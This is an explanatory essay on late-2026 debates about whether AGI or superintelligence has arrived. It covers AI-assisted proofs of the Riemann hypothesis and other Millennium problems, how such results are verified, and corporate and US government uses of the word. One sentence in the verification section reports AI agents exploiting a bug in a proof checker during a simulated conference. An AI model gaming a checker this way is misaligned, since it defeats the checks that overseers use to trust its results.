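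Company leaders have started to describe the process as under way. *2027*, a personal newsletter by therandomarchivist, quotes the Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Google's people and models were working together on the next models, so he was describing assisted research. Companies also have an interest in appearing to be ahead.

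A naive extrapolation from METR's results puts full automation less than a year away, according to thezvi. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

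These extrapolations assume that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. Companies have probably automated the easiest tasks first, and choosing a research question worth pursuing may take longer to automate than writing the code to answer it.

Even a correct forecast of full automation would not show how long takeoff will last. Research speeds up as AI takes over more of the tasks, whether *r* is 0.7 or 1.2, but this source of acceleration ends once AI does all of them. With a fixed supply of computers, progress then slows down if the strength of the whole loop is below 1 and keeps speeding up if it is above 1. A doubling of Anthropic's pace before full automation is consistent with either outcome.

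## Why is superintelligence still called hypothetical?

No study has yet shown that automated research can carry AI from the human level to superintelligence. That is one reason to call superintelligence hypothetical, but the word can mean at least four things:

- No such system exists.
- No agreed test would identify one.
- Nobody has shown that any route leads to one.
- The concept is ill-formed, so nothing could ever count as an example.

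In December 2026, it is hard to deny that there is no test for superintelligence and no proven route to it. People now argue publicly about whether a superintelligence exists, because Elon Musk said in November that it had arrived, but no current system meets researchers' published definitions. The complaint that the concept is ill-formed is the weakest of the four. "Superintelligence" is a vague word, but like "tall", it has clear cases. Almost anyone would apply it to a system that, in virtually every field, did more in a year than ten thousand experts could do in ten.

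### Has AGI already arrived?

The argument about superintelligence followed a similar one about AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists, "Welcome to the AGI era", a phrase Fried (2026) used in the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. He thought people might look back in a few years and date the creation of AGI to this model.

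Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* reported that when journalists asked whether OpenAI had now declared AGI, he avoided the question and said that AGI was not a sharply defined threshold that anyone could measure mathematically. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

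However, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The results in the table, most of which come from OpenAI, are relevant to that definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports all of them except the FrontierMath score, which comes from Hindustan Times.

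| Test | What the system has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build working attacks on flawed software | 100% |
| FrontierMath | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automate a workflow with several steps | 41.4% |

Astra does much better at mathematics and hacking than at office work, which makes up far more of the economy. This weakens the claim that it meets the charter's definition but doesn't disprove it. People also make mistakes in long workflows, and without human scores on the same tasks, it's unclear whether an office worker would score higher or lower than 41.4%.

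The most disputed result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. The test puts a system in an unfamiliar, game-like world without instructions, and it has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of these worlds.

Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with one that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness deletes the model's reasoning after every move so that ARC Prize, which runs the test, can compare models from different companies on equal terms. A person who forgot every plan after each step would also do badly in a maze, so the higher score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do in normal use.

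Neither score could show that a system is superintelligent, because people already solve nearly everything in the test. A system can only beat them by using fewer moves, which Astra did against the typical human tester on 96% of the levels when it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize said that even this result did not prove AGI, because the test's worlds are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

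The two sides are applying different standards. According to Blick, Brockman bases his case on breadth, since the same system solves hard scientific problems and does ordinary office work, using the same screens as people. ARC Prize's caveat implies that a general system must also cope with situations that have no fixed rules. Altman rejects the question. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, Astra would have to match the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, and nobody had done a comprehensive independent evaluation when it came out.

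### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Elon Musk responded by welcoming the world to the "Singularity", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, but the real count is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann linked the size of these errors to the "zeros" of a function, the inputs for which the function returns zero. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that each zero is a point on a flat map. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the zeros lie on one vertical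 line, apart from a set that mathematicians already understand. If so, the errors in the estimate are as small as possible. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved that no zero of the kind Riemann meant is more than 3/8 away from the line. Mathematicians had long known that the distance is less than 1/2, so this earlier result closed a quarter of the gap, and the new proof closed the rest.

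Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of these problems by the end of the year.

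Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Alpöge conceded that he was not yet an expert in those parts of the argument and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The proof is therefore evidence of what a gifted specialist and Claude can do together, and it is unclear how far either would have got alone.

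Claude and Levent Alpöge may have cleared something like Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence on one problem, the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. But nobody had organised ten thousand mathematicians to work on it for a decade. People may also have been closer to a proof than they appeared. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, although by his own account it has a number of problems and is far from ready.

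The proof could also become important evidence about the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that AI trained on human writing cannot get beyond human concepts. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between distant fields. If Claude's steps contain a new concept, they would be a better counterexample to the barrier than AlphaZero's games. According to Understanding AI, the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet.

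### How firm are AI's other results?

AI systems have produced several other remarkable mathematical results since September, but outsiders have checked them to very different degrees.

| Result | Announced by | What outsiders have checked | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude, 20 November | The statement and every step | A complete explanation that people can read |
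| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | OpenAI, 8 September | The computer code and the paper, which do not match | A paper that explains the proof in the code |
| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November | Nothing as of 22 November | A numerical certificate that the proof relies on |
| Yang–Mills theory, existence only | OpenAI, 26 October | That the code addresses the right problem | The written proof, which OpenAI had not released by mid-November |

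The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations allow a smoothly flowing fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that the proof covers a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. Alpöge and Buckmaster claim a stronger result, without any outside force.

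OpenAI had set its system to work on all six open Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and announced a solution to one of them. Its agents worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and the attempt cost millions of dollars. Solving even one of these problems is remarkable, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had not expected to solve any. But a list of AI's successes can mislead, because it would include this solution and leave out the five problems the same system failed to solve that week.

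A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the code OpenAI published does not match the argument in its paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists have trusted it for decades because its predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians wanted proof that it is free of contradictions. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that a committee of five physicists was satisfied on 10 November that OpenAI's model had proved this first half of the problem, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The other half, known as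 the mass gap, remains open.

The physicist Edward Witten said that the proof built on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the main obstacle was a shortage of people willing and able to do very complicated work. AI can supply enormous quantities of such work, which is one way of surpassing human organisations. Witten sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

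OpenAI also released a large batch of results in October. Understanding AI counts 706, while *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) refers to 372 papers. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas would find some. So far the results have arrived much faster than anyone can absorb them.

### Does success in mathematics carry over to other fields?

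Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, regards the Riemann proof as humanity's greatest intellectual feat, harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other field. He therefore thinks the remaining obstacles to AI outperforming the best humans in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", according to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*.

Some recent history supports Wang's view. At the end of 2024, an OpenAI model began to excel at a mathematics competition for teenagers. Wang argues that those problems required more raw intelligence than everyday programming or business work, and that the models mainly lacked knowledge and practice. Over the next two years, developers gave models much of that knowledge and practice, and AI became very good at programming.

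But a computer can check answers in programming, as it can in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research, and finds that prospect alarming. His claim is narrower than Wang's and fits the evidence from 2026 better. For example, Genewein and colleagues mention a system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. A tester can try an attack and see at once whether it works.

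Results are more tentative where the test is slow or unclear. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that over ten days in November, AI systems helped to produce both the Riemann proof, which software had checked, and a "candidate framework" for combining gravity with quantum theory. The framework may turn out to be brilliant, but physicists will have to test its predictions, and that may require experiments that nobody can yet carry out.

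Wang mentions experimentation as one of the remaining hurdles, but in medicine it is most of the work. He also assumes that whoever can do the hardest task can do the rest, but AI's abilities are uneven. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

Yann LeCun made a similar point in reply to Musk, writing that current AI would be "a rather strange kind of superintelligence." He noted that no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do.

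Other users of X replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training in how the world works, which explains why teenagers learn quickly but doesn't remove the gap. They also replied that driverless taxis already carry paying customers, which shows that machines can drive well in some places, but not that they can drive everywhere. A better reply is that Claude is not a driving system, and that some definitions of superintelligence leave out physical work. Morris and colleagues consider only non-physical tasks, so a superintelligence by their standard might be unable to cook. LeCun's objection is stronger against definitions that cover virtually every human activity, since surgeons, electricians and cooks all work with their hands.

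Current systems would fall short even if the physical tasks were excluded. Astra's scores on office work are far from superhuman, and the results in medicine, economics and law are much weaker than those in mathematics. Musk's claim is true only if "superintelligence" means being superhuman at some very difficult things, a standard that chess programs met decades ago.

### How could people grade work beyond their own ability?

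If a system surpassed every expert, people would have to judge work they could not produce and perhaps could not follow. The Riemann proof is the best example so far of how they might judge such work.

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, the language for computer-checked mathematics, and no conventional proof. (Reports that he also had a 250,000-page explanation came from a joke, as he admitted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.) No human could read that much code, so mathematicians checked it in stages:

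1. The kernel, a small program at the heart of Lean, tested every step against a few basic axioms. It rejects any step that does not follow.
2. Other kernels repeated the check. Different people have written them in different programming languages, so the same bug is unlikely to affect them all, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.
3. People looked for hidden assumptions, such as an extra axiom that would make the theorem easy to prove.
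4. People read the statement of the theorem and confirmed that it really is the Riemann hypothesis. Lean cannot do this, because it can only establish that the code proves whatever statement the author wrote.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran these checks at the University of Waterloo. His page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), records that all 175,187 files passed and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the programs they used come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. This matters because AI agents have exploited a bug in a proof checker before, at the simulated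 conference Genewein and colleagues describe.

The checkers needed only to understand the question and trust a fairly simple program. They did not have to be as good at mathematics as Claude, or even understand the argument. Understanding the proof is taking people longer than checking it did. Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic and Claude published a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original, which also passed every check. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the proof to thirteen statements in classical terms but does not fully prove any of them.

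A proof checker cannot settle questions about the world. It could verify that a theory of gravity contains no contradictions, but people need predictions or experiments to test whether apples fall as the theory describes.

People can grade a system's predictions even if they cannot follow its reasoning. An economist, for example, could ask it to forecast next year's inflation and check the answer a year later. But it takes many predictions to separate skill from luck. Suppose a system gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and the best human forecasters get 70%. On 20 questions, the system would lead by 16 to 14 on average, which could easily happen by chance. It would take about 150 questions to distinguish a lead of this size clearly from luck. At one important question a month, that is more than twelve years.

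Forecasts are also hard to grade if people act on them. If a government imports grain because of a famine warning, it may prevent the famine and make the warning look wrong. Historians who ask why the Roman Empire fell already know the outcome, so they can't test their explanations by waiting to see what happens.

Experiments are better at separating causes, because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. A hospital can give a new drug to a randomly chosen half of a group of patients without needing to understand how the system designed it. But the trial measures only what the researchers thought to measure over the period they chose. A drug could lower blood pressure for five years and damage the kidneys after ten.

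| Way of grading | What people have to understand | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The statement | Every question that depends on facts about the world |
| Prediction | The question and the outcome | Most of history, ethics and art, and questions whose answers come very late |
| Experiment | The treatment and the measurement | Most of history, ethics and art, and decisions that nobody can repeat |

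All three together still leave large parts of law, politics, philosophy and the arts without a test. Panels of experts could compare the system's work with the best human work, without being told which is which, as long as they could recognise better work when they saw it. A judge might recognise a better legal argument than she could write. But if the system argued well enough to persuade her of anything, her approval would no longer show whether its argument was right.

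A simpler problem is that the best systems are approaching perfect scores on existing tests. A model that scores 98% can gain only two more points, however much more capable it becomes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has raised this concern, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Harder questions help for a while, but somebody has to know the answers or have a way to check them.

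### What would change the label?

The exchange between Musk and LeCun was a dispute about a word, since neither of them referred to a published definition. Informed people could seriously disagree about whether a superintelligence exists if they saw evidence such as this:

- One system, without special training for each field, does better than the leading specialists in fields where answers take a long time to check, as well as in mathematics and programming.
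- It chooses its own research questions and approaches, and does about as well without human partners as with them.
- It completes projects that take teams of people years, and finds and repairs its own mistakes along the way.
- It introduces a concept that specialists agree is new and then find useful.

At a conference in October, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said that a superintelligent system might be only a year to 18 months away, NDTV reported. He also said that current models still struggle with some tasks that people find straightforward. Critics would probably focus on such tasks, and their objection would be reasonable for as long as the tasks were easy to find.

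General acceptance would require results that held up over time and that outsiders could reproduce on a system they could access. Sceptics could make the test fairer by naming the tasks in advance, so that nobody could select only the successes afterwards. Many people found the Riemann hypothesis convincing partly because it had been the standard example of a hard problem for decades. A system that passed several such tests in unrelated fields, with all failures reported, would be very hard to dismiss.

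Acceptance would also take time, even with excellent evidence. The Clay Institute recognises a solution to a Millennium problem only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, scrutinised for at least two years and generally accepted by mathematicians, even though software can check every step of a proof. If a system surpassed the best doctors in 2027 and designed its first drugs that year, trials of those drugs could still be under way in the mid-2030s.

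## What do companies and governments mean by the word?

Companies and governments started using the word "superintelligence" before there was agreement on what it means. In 2023 OpenAI used it for future systems that it said the world should prepare to govern. By December 2026 several companies had made superintelligence their stated goal, Meta was using the word to promote a product, and the US government had adopted it as the official name for all artificial intelligence.

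### OpenAI changes its aim

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* on OpenAI's website. They described superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought AI systems might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They suggested that the world would eventually need an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit the most powerful projects.

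The post does not specify how large a "dramatic" difference is. Its forecast is also easier to meet than most research definitions, because it covers only most fields, and because a company could match a corporation's output by running millions of systems, each no better than an ordinary employee. This vagueness mattered little in a post about regulation, because inspectors could start work once a project passed some limit on computing power, without deciding whether it had produced a superintelligence.

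The missing definition mattered more once superintelligence became OpenAI's goal. In *Reflections*, a blog post from January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it, and was starting to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He did not define that sense, though he expected superintelligent tools to speed up scientific discovery enormously. That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company".

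"AGI" had become an awkward word for OpenAI because money depended on it. Fletcher and Khan, who call companies' definitions of AGI "political instruments", describe leaked documents in which OpenAI and its investor Microsoft tied the arrival of AGI to $100 billion in profits. Under their partnership, independent experts must verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI. Fletcher and Khan suspect that such a threshold rewards a company for delaying the announcement or staying vague about what its systems can do. No similar clause about superintelligence is publicly known, so OpenAI could announce superintelligence as its new goal without starting a contract dispute. That would be convenient for OpenAI, but there is no evidence that it was the reason for the change.

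### A company with one product

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence that June with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their founding statement says that superintelligence is "within reach" and that the company has one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. It would sell nothing else in the meantime, so that commercial pressure could not distract it.

The statement defines neither "safe" nor "superintelligence". Sutskever was a little more specific in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he accepted a description of superintelligence as a mind that can learn to do every job, not one that already knows how. Under that description, a newly finished superintelligence might know less about tax law than a good accountant. The description resembles the proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues to judge a system by how quickly it learns.

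Safe Superintelligence has consistently used "superintelligence" for something that does not exist yet. But it has no products, so outsiders have very little to test and must rely on the company's own account of how close it is to building superintelligence.

### Meta's "personal superintelligence"

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the company's AI work into a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It included the teams already building Meta's ordinary AI models and products, so the name described an ambition more than the teams' daily work.

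Outlook India quotes Zuckerberg defining superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". Taken literally, this is stricter than either of Bostrom's definitions, which allow a few exceptions. A system that beat every scientist alive but could not judge whether a joke would offend someone would not qualify. But the definition leaves open how far ahead the system must be, and whether "human intelligence" means one person's or a whole research field's.

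A month after creating the labs, Zuckerberg published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. It described AI that knows its users well and helps them reach their own goals, create things and be better friends. He contrasted this with a plan he attributed to others in the industry, to automate all valuable work with a central superintelligence. "Personal" therefore refers to who controls the system and what it is for. An assistant could be personal in this sense without being more intelligent than its owner.

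By October 2026 Zuckerberg was connecting the phrase to Muse, Meta's current family of AI models, which people could already use. "Muse is how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*. This could mean that Muse will eventually develop into a superintelligence, or that anyone who opens the app today is using one. Only the first reading fits his own definition, since no current model surpasses people in every way. Investors had reason to care which he meant, because Meta was raising nearly $100 billion by selling stock.

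Meta's Alexandr Wang made a stronger claim in November. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on X, adding that what humanity did over the next year would have great consequences. He was also worried about recursive self-improvement. Outlook India, which reported the post, pointed out that an executive's assessment is not proof. The claim is also hard to disprove, because if superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, Wang could say that it is still on its way.

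### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025 with an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He defined humanist superintelligence as very advanced AI that always serves people. It would have limited independence and would tend to focus on particular problems, such as diagnosing illness or finding new sources of clean energy.

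Most definitions of superintelligence describe what a system can do, but much of Suleyman's describes how it should behave. That makes sense as a design goal, since a hospital may well prefer an excellent diagnostic system that cannot trade shares. But a system that outperforms every doctor at diagnosis and can do nothing else is still narrow, so Morris and colleagues would not count it as a superintelligence. The essay does not specify how many fields a humanist superintelligence must cover, or how its makers could guarantee that a system far more capable than they are would *always* serve people. Researchers have not worked out how to guarantee this for any kind of superintelligence.

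### Executive Order 14434

These companies at least used the word for something beyond ordinary AI. In September 2026 President Donald Trump gave it to the whole technology.

Trump proposed the name in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September, within about a week of the speech.

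Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the text. Its main provisions are:

- Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits.
- The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms wherever the rule applies.
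- Agencies do not have to change existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents, and the wording of laws stays as it is.
- For now, "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence.
- Within 60 days, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, must propose a new legal definition.

The order gives as its reasons that today's frontier models do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence, and that they help people achieve what was previously impossible in science, medicine and nearly every other field. A White House fact sheet, which 1news.az's *Белый дом* quotes in Russian, makes a similar case. The fact sheet also applies the new name retroactively. It credits Trump with removing Biden administration measures on "SI" that it describes as harmful, although nobody used that name for them at the time.

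The reasons apply to far fewer systems than the definition covers. Only a few systems are speeding up medical research, but the order also renames the software that recommends films. Kratsios could propose a definition limited to the most capable systems, which would fit the reasons better. If Congress adopted it, agencies would need a new name for the ordinary AI that no longer counted as Super Intelligence.

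Trump's own explanation to reporters was that "Artificial Intelligence is like fake news," according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The word "artificial" can mean either "made by people" or "not genuine", and the computer scientist John McCarthy, who used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, did not mean that the intelligence would be fake. But Trump was rebranding AI "with an existing term of art", as Croxton (2026) wrote in *'Super Intelligence'* for the defence news site Defense One. "Superior intelligence", which lost the poll, would have caused less confusion because it had no established technical meaning.

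### What the order changed

The order changes very little for most companies, according to *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Arnold & Porter. The order does not alter any statute, place any duty on private companies or set any penalty. But agencies have begun to comply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes much of the government's technical guidance on AI, posted a notice that it was updating its language. On 9 November the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, announced remarks from a roundtable on "machine-understandable data in the age of super intelligence", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data* (2026).

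A government agency that "will not acknowledge" the term "AI" might object to a company's proposal that uses it, but a company that quotes a law or an old contract must keep the original wording. Arnold & Porter recommend choosing the language of proposals carefully.

The deadline for the new definition was 28 November. By 4 December there were no news reports that Kratsios had delivered a proposal, and no text was known to be public. He may have sent one privately, since the order does not require him to publish it. A proposal would have no legal effect until Congress passed it. A broader or narrower definition would then change which products are covered by every law that relies on the present one.

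Trump has described the rule as if it applied to everyone. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November he complained that Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial", and announced that SEC chairman Paul Atkins would soon make the new term mandatory. "Like me, he likes ACCURACY in language!" he added, in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

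Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately explained what this meant. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) suggests that the SEC could issue guidance to publicly traded companies, or have its staff question those that write "AI" in their filings. A binding rule would probably require a formal process, including an estimate of what the change would cost companies, and could face a lawsuit alleging that it violated the constitutional right to free speech. It is unclear whether any of these measures would apply to television presenters.

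Critics objected to compulsory language as well as to the word. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* quotes Billy Binion of the magazine Reason, who saw little difference between Trump's demand and the language policing that people often accuse progressives of.

### Who says "SI" and who says "AI"?

The day after Trump signed the order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the name "Artificial Intelligence", whatever the federal government calls it. His order also says that a new name cannot distract "a person of normal intelligence" from the failure to deal with AI's safety risks, according to Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*.

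Company leaders also use different terms. When they discussed their third-quarter results with investors, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk said "super intelligence", while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet continued to say "AI", according to a CNBC report described in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. At a White House event, Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI". The leaders' choices of term do not closely match their research goals, since Microsoft has its own superintelligence team. Some may have wanted to please the president and others to avoid confusing investors, but their motives are not clear from what they said on the calls.

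The new name has had a mixed reception abroad. The United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on 25 September, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In the American account, both governments agreed to the term, and Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. But China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

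The word now appears in the names of American agreements and institutions that deal with existing technology. On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on monitoring and auditing AI models. It asks for these controls from every company "training and deploying frontier models", work that was already under way. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the country ahead. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have promised to hire their outside auditors by the end of 2026. The auditors will examine models that exist now, not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

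### Does superintelligence exist?

The sentence "Superintelligence already exists" is true in the official American sense and false in the usual research sense.

U.S. law (*15 U.S.C. § 9401*) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system takes in information about its surroundings, automatically turns it into a model, and uses the model to work out options.

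The order's definition of a Super Intelligence includes ordinary spam filters, which have been in use for decades. People give a spam filter the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox. It reads incoming messages, learns which features are typical of junk, predicts whether a new message is junk and moves it to another folder if so.

| System | "Super Intelligence" under the order? | Superintelligence to Morris and colleagues? | Superintelligence to Genewein and colleagues? |
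|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | No | No |
| A system better than every human at most non-physical tasks | Yes | Yes | Only if it also beats tens of thousands of coordinated experts |

Legislators have added another meaning. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, describes a bill covering systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to what most researchers call AGI.

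Two honest people can therefore give opposite answers to the same question even if they agree about the machines themselves. Some ordinary statements also become confusing. A government scientist who wanted to say that AI might one day lead to superintelligence would have to write that Super Intelligence might one day lead to superintelligence. The capital letters and the space give readers a clue, but a listener at a hearing couldn't tell the two terms apart. Opinion polls could suffer too, because if a pollster asked people whether they were worried about super intelligence, some would answer about chatbots and others about a machine that could outthink humanity.

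### Is the word just marketing?

The US government hoped a new name would improve public opinion of AI, Hindustan Times reported, at a time when many Americans blamed the technology for higher electricity bills and lost jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of people wanted stricter limits on AI, and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. A different name seems unlikely to change either answer, since it would not reduce the electricity a data centre uses.

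Companies have a financial motive to use the word, because they are asking investors for enormous sums and "superintelligence" suggests a much larger reward than "a better chatbot" does. The motive doesn't make their forecasts wrong, but it is a good reason to want evidence for them.

Tom's Guide, a consumer technology site, worries that people who believe a chatbot is a superintelligence may assume it knows better than they do, and so check its answers less carefully or let it act for them more often. For example, a man who asks "AI" whether he can take two medicines together might also ring a pharmacist, but he might not bother if he thinks the chatbot is a "superintelligence". The worry is plausible, though Tom's Guide offers no experiment that measures how much difference the word makes.

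The label can also draw attention away from what a product does now. A firm considering letting GPT-6 Astra run its invoicing would learn more from the model's score on multi-step workflows than from any name. Unlike "AI", the word "superintelligence" implies that the firm needn't worry about errors in its invoices, but neither term indicates how common those errors will be.

In the companies' defence, some of them really are trying to build systems that far surpass people, and the public is better off knowing it. If OpenAI described its work only as "improving our products", voters and regulators would have less reason to ask whether anyone should be building a superintelligence at all. Tom's Guide accepts part of this argument, and says companies are free to pursue superintelligence and to explain why they think it is within reach. This defence works well for Safe Superintelligence, which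 has never claimed to have reached its goal, and for OpenAI's posts of 2023 and 2025, which are about the future. It works less well for Zuckerberg's sentence about Muse, which does not clearly separate the goal from the product. It does not work for the executive order, because renaming existing software, including every spam filter, does not inform the public of anyone's aims.

A company could show that its goal is serious by saying in advance how outsiders would know it had succeeded. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested a test for a lower threshold that he calls "transformative AI", as Fletcher and Khan describe. In his "Economic Turing Test", an employer takes on an AI agent to do a job without knowing that it is an AI, and the agent passes if the employer decides to hire it. AI becomes transformative when it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. The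 test has gaps, since an employer can hire someone who turns out to be bad at the job, but outsiders could run it and publish the results. None of the statements in which OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Meta and Microsoft announced their pursuit of superintelligence includes a comparable test.

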